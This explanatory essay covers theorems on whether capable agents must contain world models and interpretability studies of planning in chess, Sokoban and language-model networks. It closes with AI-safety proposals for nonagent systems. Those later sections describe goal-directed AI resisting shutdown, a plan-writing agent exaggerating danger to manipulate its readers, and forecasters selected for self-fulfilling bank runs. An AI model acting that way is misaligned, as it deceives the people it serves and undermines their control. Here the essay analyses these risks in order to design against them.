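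Suppose a robot works in a building with an unreliable lift. When it presses the call button, the lift comes with probability *p*, which we want to find out. We give the robot a choice between two alternatives:

- wave, then press the button on ten occasions and have the lift come *at most k* times
- nod, then press the button on ten occasions and have the lift come *more than k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the lift comes, so it can only pick the likelier alternative. Its first action shows which one it picked. We then repeat the question with different values of *k*. If *p* is 0.3, the chances are as follows:

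| *k* | At most *k* | More than *k* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Nod |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Nod |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Nod |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wave |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wave |

A perfect robot switches from nodding to waving at *k* = 3, so we estimate *p* as 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can make some wrong choices, so it might switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which would give an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment from the robot's behavior alone.

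### How accurate the model must be

The paper's bound on the error of the estimate *p̂* is

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition probability of 0.5, no failures and goals of depth 51, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Each attempt takes two items in the sequence (pressing the button and seeing what happens), and the opening wave or nod takes one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts.

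Even an agent that usually fails must carry an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 for long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound on the model's error is about 0.32 at depth 51 and falls to 0.1 at depth 501.

Richens and colleagues also state that, when δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*. The paper's appendix proves this bound separately from the formula above, in which the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n* even when there are no failures. The formula above comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a rough limit on how far a random quantity strays from its average, and it holds for every failure rate and every depth above 1. The faster rate relies on the number of successes approximately following a bell curve when there are many attempts, so it holds only for long goals and nearly perfect agents.

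The worked example shows how loose the general formula can be. With 25 attempts and *p* = 0.5, a perfect robot switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. The error is 0.02, a fifth of the maximum the formula allows.

This accuracy does not extend to rare events. If the lift caught fire once in every thousand calls, the error bound at depth 51 would be about 0.006, six times the true probability. The robot could treat fires as impossible and still meet the standard.

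### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula requires a depth greater than 1, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that cares only about the next state needs a model. Theorem 2 shows that it doesn't need one. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its policy can't be used to narrow down any of the transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot can press either of two call buttons, and its goal is to have the lift there at the next step. If it presses the left-hand button, we learn only that this button is at least as good as the other. Both might work 1 percent of the time, or both 99 percent. The robot needs only a ranking of the buttons, which it could follow without any information about how often either one works.

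This helps explain why some of the simpler cases manage without a model. A thermostat has one goal and responds to the current temperature. The toy in the hedge maze faces a long task, but it's always the same one, and a single rule covers it. The theorem doesn't apply to either, or to Rodney Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert. Richens and colleagues present their result as a reply to Brooks's view that a robot can do without a model. It is a good reply if the robot has to take on many different long tasks, but not if it was built for only one.

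A driver who can visit any of a hundred addresses in any order is closer to what the theorem covers. Real roads don't meet its assumptions exactly, because conditions change and she can't see the whole city. But if something like the theorem holds for her, her brain must contain a lot of information about the roads, even if she never uses it on her usual drive home.

### New goals and new worlds

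Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with one that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 about agents that adapt to changes in their environment instead of to new goals. According to the earlier theorem, an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what.

Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose pressing the button starts the lift's motor and lights a lamp at the same moment. To pursue any goal, the robot only needs to know how likely each combination of motor and lamp is after each action. But if someone might unscrew the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp's circuit powers the motor or the motor powers the lamp. Those probabilities are usually compatible with both.

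### An experiment with 20 states

To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the method to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's choices.

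With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. For the best-trained agents, it rose to 0.066 with goals of depth 10. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for it to work.

But the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, which they used to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It isn't evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

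### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent that blurs its switching point by sometimes choosing at random still needs a model to do well, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent could then toss a coin to choose between waving and nodding. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For 25 attempts, *p* = 0.5 and no failures, the limit on the error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

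Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, much simpler questions are enough. We could ask the robot to choose between having the lift come once and having it fail to come several times in a row. If *p* is 0.3, three failures in a row (0.34) are more likely than one success, but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. We can infer from those two choices that *p* is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

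The most surprising extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, because the either-or goals have no deadline. After its first action, the robot can wander at random and will eventually press the button often enough. Cifuentes points out that the robot reasons only at the first step, when it decides which alternative is more likely. Adding a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

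The goals are also about the real states of the world, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the robot observes, it might not need a model. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, the robot's actions would make no difference to what it observed.

### Good on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well on average over a set of test goals, because it is unrealistic to expect it to meet a standard on every goal. It also allows the agent to choose randomly. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability 0.9, and the agent picks the worse side 20 percent of the time. It wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is about 18 percent below the best possible. An agent that does well on average therefore can't often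 pick the wrong side when one side is clearly better, though it can pick either side when the odds are nearly even.

When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, simple bets no longer reveal the probabilities it assigns to events. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.6 will bet the same way as one that gives it 0.9. Nayebi proves that two environments can differ in this way and still call for the same bet in every test. To recover the probability, we have to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the event to a 70 percent lottery but not to an 80 percent one, it must put the event's probability between 70 and 80 percent.

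Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense, an agent's good average performance is enough for these methods to recover approximately what each action would do. In general, they can't recover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, just as the aspirin trial couldn't show whether a woman who recovered would have recovered anyway. For example, if two call buttons each work half the time, the best choices for every goal are the same whether the buttons always work on the same occasions or always on opposite ones.

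In a world where chance plays a role, an agent can be as competent as possible without being able to answer questions about what would have happened if it had acted differently. In a world without chance, knowing what each action does is enough to answer them. People ask such questions constantly, perhaps to learn from mistakes or assign blame, but the theorems give no reason to think that every competent agent must.

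### What an agent has to remember

An agent that has to track hidden information needs a memory as well as a model. To argue this, Nayebi supposes that one history makes an event 90 percent likely and another makes it 10 percent likely, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average chance of winning is 50 percent however it bets. An agent that remembered the difference would win 90 percent of the time.

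If two agents both do nearly perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories must group histories in the same way. They may encode these groups differently, but each encoding can be translated into the other. This is closer to strong equivalence than one might expect from a result about behaviour, but it covers only what the agents store. They could still use different steps to turn the same memory into action.

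*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) tests the need for memory in a small grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent must discover this by trying them. The researchers trained each type of neural network eight times.

A network without a memory succeeded in 19 percent of episodes. Picking a branch at random would have given 50 percent, but the network often stayed at the fork until time ran out. A similar network that also received its last three steps as input succeeded 88 percent of the time, and one whose input included whether the controls were swapped always succeeded. Yamin and colleagues then tried to detect from the networks' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the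 fork, they did no better than chance. On later visits, they were right at least 97 percent of the time for the networks with a memory, but only half the time for the one without.

They also prove that an observer can approximately recover the local effects of actions from an agent's memory. But this theorem assumes that the memory already contains enough information to estimate how well each action would do on a rich set of test goals, so it gives weaker support to the claim that competence requires a model. A three-step memory is also very limited. Like the device with two buttons, the network needed information about what each control did, but the experiment doesn't show that it planned.

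### Models in pieces

Real agents know some parts of their world much better than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, no fixed limit on its failure rate holds as goals get longer. Small weaknesses multiply over repeated steps. If an agent does 99 percent as well as possible at one step, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success is less than 1 percent of the best possible. A standard that covers every goal would therefore exclude nearly every real agent.

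Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals that depend only on that transition, and if it passes, they can tightly limit its model's error there. In one comparison with a goal depth of 100, their limit was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. For transitions where the agent fails the test, they prove that a wrong model can fit its behaviour, so we can't infer what the agent knows from its behaviour.

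They tried this in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. As in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, this agent planned with an explicit model. The examiner must also know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, before certifying that the agent knows it. The method can therefore only test an agent's knowledge of a world we already understand.

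### A lookup table would pass

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model for planning or anything else. Similarly, someone could work out the speed of every train from a complete railway timetable, although the timetable performs no calculations.

A lookup table with an entry for every goal and history would satisfy the theorems, because they apply to any policy that performs well enough, however it works. The table could be small if it covered only the goals used in the proof. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 thresholds for each, the table needs 50,000 one-bit entries, or about 6 kilobytes. A device could look up which way to bet, make the matching first move, and then wander at random, as in Cifuentes's argument.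 It would do as well as possible on those goals without planning.

The table does contain a world model, which becomes obvious when we shrink it. The bets for each transition change only once as the threshold rises, so we only need to store the threshold at which they change. The table then becomes a list of 2,000 numbers, each giving a transition probability to roughly the nearest twenty-fifth. As the theorem shows, the device must contain this information, but it only compares one stored number with a threshold.

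A defender of the theorem could reply that this device is good only at the test goals, while a general agent must be good at every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could cover every goal of depth 51, even for a tiny world. As with Block's table of conversations, a real system that did as well would have to use something much smaller than a table, and a world model is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect planning in very general systems, but it depends on limits on size, which are not part of the theorems.

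### What a theorem about planning would need

No theorem about inputs and outputs alone can show that a system plans, just as a sorted list can't show whether mergesort or quicksort produced it. A proof would need a further premise, and limits on the system's resources are the most promising one. A limit on program length, like the one Altair and colleagues proposed, favours systems that calculate their answers over systems that store them. A limit on time favours stored answers. A chess program that looks four moves ahead may have to score more than a million positions, but one with a stored reply can answer at once. The theorem would have to identify combinations of length and time limits that only a planner can meet, which means ruling out every possible shortcut, and that is usually very hard to prove.

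It would also need a definition of planning that applies to mechanisms. The definition should include the chess program, exclude the device with two buttons, and specify the level of description at which to look for the plan.

Another approach is to change what a system has stored and see whether its choices change to match. If we altered the robot's record of how often the lift comes, a planner should start taking the stairs on every errand where the new record makes them the better choice. Richens and colleagues warn that arguments of this kind can be circular, because assuming that an agent adapts sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a serious problem for a proof, but less so for an experimenter, who can make the change in a particular system and observe whether it adapts.

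## Do trained neural networks plan or only react?

Trained neural networks are well suited to testing such changes. A network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Gradient descent adjusts these weights until the network's outputs score well, regardless of the process that produces them. Researchers can also record and alter any number inside the network while it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. If networks that nobody designed to plan turn out to contain plans, this is evidence that competence involves planning, at least in similar tasks.

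### Reading and changing a network's activity

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. *Probing* means training a small, separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some variable from these activations, such as the move after a chess player's next one. If the probe predicts correctly on cases it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that variable.

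A probe can mislead in two ways. It might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers also try it on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Or the network might contain the information but not use it. For example, a probe could estimate the time of day from a thermostat's temperature reading, though the thermostat doesn't use the time.

The second method, *intervention*, deals with this problem. Researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. If some activations represent a plan to turn left, replacing them with the ones for turning right should make the system turn right. Random damage can also change behaviour, so researchers compare the result with the effect of similar changes to other activations.

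### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without generating any sequences of moves. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search through sequences of moves, evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and the largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict them. To play, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest estimate.

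In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because people resign lost positions and programs don't. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. It can't have done this from memory, because only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data.

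In "amortized planning", the search happens in advance and training compresses its results into the network's weights. This is like caching decisions, except that the network can also handle new situations. It compares options by scoring every legal move, but nothing in its design makes it work out what would happen after each one.

The network also can't stick to a plan, because its only input is the current board. In a winning position, several moves may get the top score, so it may start one checkmating attack, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes fail to win. Letting Stockfish choose between the top moves in such positions solved this.

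Good chess play doesn't show how far ahead a network looks. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. But a program could recognise a fortress from the arrangement of the pieces, without working through the moves that follow.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with search. They removed the search and examined the network that suggests moves, which has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected 22,500 puzzles from a set of 900,000, keeping those that this network could solve but a weaker one couldn't.

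In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 yet.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected which move the network preferred. They then ran the network on the changed position and copied its activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original position. When they copied the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10, the odds of the correct move fell sharply, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's square and the one they had altered, would reduce it only to about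 37 percent.

The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It does this through one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind in the network. Setting that number to zero would cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when the network had random weights.

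So the network represents a move it might make later and uses it to choose a move now. But the study used hard puzzles that the network had solved, and followed only the best line of play in each. It didn't test whether the network compares different lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network looks further ahead and considers alternative lines. A probe could recover some information about the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, but only with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles used to study alternatives, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers both. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.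 One would expect a general planning procedure to depend less on such details.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. It collects 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, and 87 percent of their solutions involved a sacrifice. The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, but the last layers usually favoured a quieter move.

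Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The network's original mistake resembles that of a driver who knows her new address but still turns towards her old house, in that a response that usually works overrides the right answer even though it is available.

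### Pushing boxes

Leela's network learned from games in which a search program chose the moves, so its look-ahead may imitate that search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that did not learn from a search program's moves. It played Sokoban levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps, without a separate model of the game.

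The researchers called the network a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

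The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network dropped a route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it forms them.

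To test whether the network acts on its plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

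| Layer changed | Player's route, learned patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Damage alone would be unlikely to produce these results, because the network still had to solve the level.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similarly trained Sokoban network. Some of its activations store the direction in which to push a box from each square. The weights connecting them encode how each push changes the box's position, and the network uses these weights to extend a path one square at a time. If the path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets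 another path take over.

These weights are part of a world model, and the network uses them to plan. The theorem about general agents doesn't establish this, since it shows only that a policy carries enough information to reconstruct a model.

Planning may be unusually easy to learn in Sokoban, because the network's activations form a grid that matches the board square for square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

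### Choosing a rhyme

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's researchers guessed that its model Claude wrote verse without much forethought and found a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

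The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity they could match to a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases.

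"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems investigated. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model studied, may not always plan, or the method may have missed some of the plans. The method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the paper estimates that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations at the end of many lines that rhymed with one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it wrote. Without this steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote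 "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A changed rhyme doesn't by itself show planning. In every model, the steering worked at the last word of the first line, so it might only have changed the model's record of the sound to match. The rhyme would then have changed even if the model chose it at the last moment. But the words in the middle of the second line changed too. When the researchers removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to finish what remained, it produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, for both steered and unsteered lines. Similarly, when they steered the answer to a question from "eye" towards "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

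The rhyme is a plan in Bratman's sense, because the model selects the word that will end the line and fits the intermediate words to it, though the plan covers only one line. It is less clear that the model plans in the sense of predicting and comparing outcomes. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which shows that there were two candidates, but not that the model predicted how a line ending in each would turn out.

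### Giant tables of small circuits

A writer on AI safety proposed in early 2026 that language models are competent without being organised like agents. On this view, a model is like a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits instead of finished answers. Each circuit performs only a few steps in sequence, and its output can serve as another's input. The writer's main evidence is that models that fail at a problem often seem to try one strategy after another, without using the details of a failure to design a better attempt.

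A trained neural network is very different from Ned Block's lookup table, which would need more entries than the universe could hold. One very speculative guess is that a model with a trillion weights might hold fewer than 10¹⁵ circuits. If that is anywhere near right, nearly all of the model's ability must come from how its circuits combine.

Lindsey and colleagues found circuits combining in this way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento". The replacement wouldn't have changed a stored answer to the whole question, though the model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

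The same model also contains something like small lookup tables. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the sum is near 92, while a separate feature matches the final digits 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. For example, it predicts that switching from chess to "chmess", a version with slightly different rules, would hurt a language model's play much more than a person's. The theory also allows a model to succeed at a rare task if it can split the task into common ones.

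This exception could cover almost anything. Claude's training data can't have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one until Levent Alpöge and Claude found theirs in November 2026. A defender of the theory would have to say that each step of the proof resembled something in the data. That may be true, but it may be equally true of a human mathematician's proof. The theory needs a measure of similarity that can be applied before the model attempts a task. Otherwise, it can explain any success afterwards. The theory also leaves the process largely unexplained, because a model could learn to plan from examples.

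Critics of the circuits proposal point out that shallow steps can add up to reasoning. In principle, enough simple logic gates can carry out any computation. Later steps can also use a model's earlier activations, so the model doesn't have to fit everything it has worked out into the next token. *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* argues that the networks are too wide for the number of steps they perform in sequence. One reply is that a model can write out its reasoning and so make progress it couldn't make in a single pass. How much this helps depends on how well training teaches the model to use what it writes.

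Critics also point out that people rely heavily on stored patterns, as the fire officers and chess masters did. If this ruled out agency, many expert decisions would not be the acts of agents. But people can also hold a problem in mind and examine it from several sides, and the writer who proposed the circuits view suspects that models are worse at this. Whether a model plans depends on whether its circuits together represent possible futures and use them to choose. Finding small circuits doesn't settle this, since people plan with neurons that are simple too.

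### How much planning?

It makes more sense to ask how much a system plans than whether it plans or reacts. In chess, for example, a player who could judge every position perfectly would only need to try each legal move and judge the result, while one who could follow every line to the end of the game would need no other way to judge positions. Real players combine looking ahead with judgment, and even Deep Blue had to stop searching at some point and score the positions it had reached.

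Planning varies in several ways, so a single number can't describe it. A Sokoban plan can cover an entire level but is useless outside Sokoban. A rhyme plan can work with many sounds and subjects, though it lasts for only one line. Leela's chess network seems to evaluate alternative lines of play, but it doesn't always play the move its look-ahead supports. Some systems, such as an ordinary thermostat, don't plan at all, because nothing in them represents a future state like the temperature an hour from now.

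How much planning we find also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Leela's network looks a few moves ahead by itself, but the full engine also runs a search outside the network. Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough search, the engine recovered the solutions the network had found and then discarded. Language models also often work inside larger systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents in which a model predicts text, while ordinary software stores its memories, runs its tools, and decides when to retry or stop. If the software makes the model write several plans and test them, the whole system plans even if the model alone does not.

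## Can AI do an agent's work without being an agent?

Developers can make an agent by surrounding a text predictor with software that plans. They can also try to remove the agency from a capable system. Many AI safety researchers want this because a system that chooses actions by their consequences may resist being switched off, which would stop it from pursuing its goal. Arbital uses "advanced nonagent" for a powerful program that leaves out or alters part of the loop of observing, modeling, forecasting, choosing and acting. Such a design fails if the program needs the missing part, or if that part comes back in another form.

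### The planning oracle

An *oracle*, in AI safety, is a system that answers questions and leaves the acting to people. A *planning oracle* writes plans for them. An ordinary agent whose only possible action was to issue a plan would choose the plan π with the highest value of

E[*U* | do(π)],

where *U* is utility, E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and do(π) means issuing the plan. This average includes the plan's effect on its readers. The planning oracle instead maximises

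E[*U* | do(π), people carry out π].

It assumes that people will follow the plan and makes no attempt to raise the chance that they do.

Suppose a city asks how to reduce deaths in heat waves, and a plan that nobody carries out saves nobody.

| Plan | Lives saved if carried out | Chance that the city carries it out | Lives saved on average by issuing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the worst housing | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
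| Open cooling centres | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Open cooling centres, with a report that exaggerates the danger | 600 | 99% | 594 |

The agent issues the exaggerated report, while the planning oracle recommends rebuilding the housing. The oracle assigns the last two plans the same value, so exaggerating has no advantage. It can still find good plans, but it can't allow for its readers' reluctance.

The formula as written is flawed because it treats people's obedience as evidence about their circumstances. Suppose the oracle assigns equal probability to a city being prosperous (with a well-being score of 100) or struggling (40). A clinic would add 10 points, and either kind of city would build one. An opera house would add 1 point, but only a prosperous city would build it. If the city builds the clinic, its expected score is 80. If it builds the opera house, it must be prosperous, so its expected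 score is 101. The oracle therefore recommends the opera house. Treating obedience as an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense solves this, because the opera house then scores only 71, compared with 80 for the clinic.

The oracle's best plan might also be to build a powerful agent and put it in charge of the city, in which case people would create an agent by following the plan. Even if the plan involves no such agent, the oracle still searches for whatever scores highest on *U*. If *U* leaves out something people care about, the plan may sacrifice it in a step that nobody reading the plan understands.

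Restricting an agent to text isn't enough to make it a planning oracle. Arbital points out that the agent would still choose its words for their effects, and that its readers would be part of the environment it was trying to change. In the heat-wave example, it would issue the exaggerated report.

### Imitators, estimators and learned policies

An *imitator* outputs whatever a particular person would be likely to output. For example, it might copy an experienced dispatcher at a haulage firm, giving the instructions she would be likely to give even if others would work better. But when a bridge closes, the dispatcher compares detours, so predicting her instruction accurately may require comparing them too. The imitator then contains her planning but need not share her goals, much as a novelist can plan a murder for a character without wanting anyone dead. If software passes the imitator's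 instructions straight to the drivers, the lorries still go where the dispatcher would have sent them.

Researchers disagree about how much a language model picks up people's goals from their writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, and that developers usually make it goal-directed through further training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), stresses that people with goals wrote the text, so the patterns a model learns carry those goals. Both could be right, because a model might reproduce many human aims, each in the contexts where people express it, without having any one aim that persists across contexts.

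A system that only estimates probabilities leaves its users a lot of choosing to do. A plan with ten steps and three options at each step has 59,049 versions, and the users have to decide which ones to ask about. Arbital also raises the possibility that the estimator would be safe but useless, unable to manage its own thinking because deciding what to think about next itself means choosing an action by its consequences.

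Estimators can also influence what they predict. Suppose a published forecast below 50 percent leaves a bank with a 20 percent chance of failing, while a higher forecast starts a run on the bank and raises the chance to 95 percent. Forecasts of 20 percent and 95 percent would both be correct once published, but the average squared error would be 0.16 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers kept the versions of the estimator whose published forecasts had the lowest error, they would favour versions that cause bank runs, without intending to.

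To get a *learned policy*, developers reward good behaviour and let training find a network that produces it, instead of writing a planner themselves. Arbital warns that the best policies may work out consequences internally, where the designers can't easily see it. This has already happened on a small scale in the networks that learned to plan in Sokoban.

### Services instead of agents

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without any single system that pursues goals in the world at large. Each service would do a bounded job with limited time and resources, and then stop. To develop a drug, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic, and a third work out how to make the non-toxic ones. People would choose between the results. Services would also build new services,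 so AI could speed up its own development without any one program rewriting itself.

Agency could return through the connections between services. If someone added a service that read the results, chose the next job and ordered it, the collection would complete the whole loop, even though each service still did one bounded job. There would be pressure to add such a service because people do these steps slowly.

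Drexler's proposal describes how an industry might be organised, so no single experiment could test it. Developers have largely done the opposite. Bengio describes how they train general models to reason, and then to use software and deal with people to complete tasks. This counts against the proposal as a forecast of what companies would build, but it is much weaker evidence against Drexler's claim that agents aren't necessary, because hardly anyone has tried to do without them on the same scale.

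### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build an advanced nonagent is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as depending on three things that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the range of actions open to a system). The paper proposes making the system as intelligent as possible while limiting its goal-directedness and affordances.

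Scientist AI's central component is the Predictor, a network that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Predictor should work and argues that training is unlikely to give it hidden goals.

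The design addresses the imitator's problem by labelling the training data. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code go in as plain facts. If a newspaper prints "the bank is safe", the training data includes the fact that this newspaper printed those words on that date. The Predictor must still estimate whether the bank is safe, partly because the answer helps to explain why the newspaper said so. This labelling lets the Predictor treat lies and threats as evidence about the people who wrote them, rather than as a style to continue.

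Bengio and colleagues address the estimator's problem by requiring *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never favours a Predictor because of what its published answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Later events can enter the data for a future version, but only as ordinary records, so nobody would select a version for forecasts that came true by starting bank runs. The Predictor can still predict what would happen after each possible forecast. When more than one forecast would come true, a separate program called the *scaffold* chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. If the rule is to prefer the less harmful result, the scaffold publishes the 20 percent forecast.

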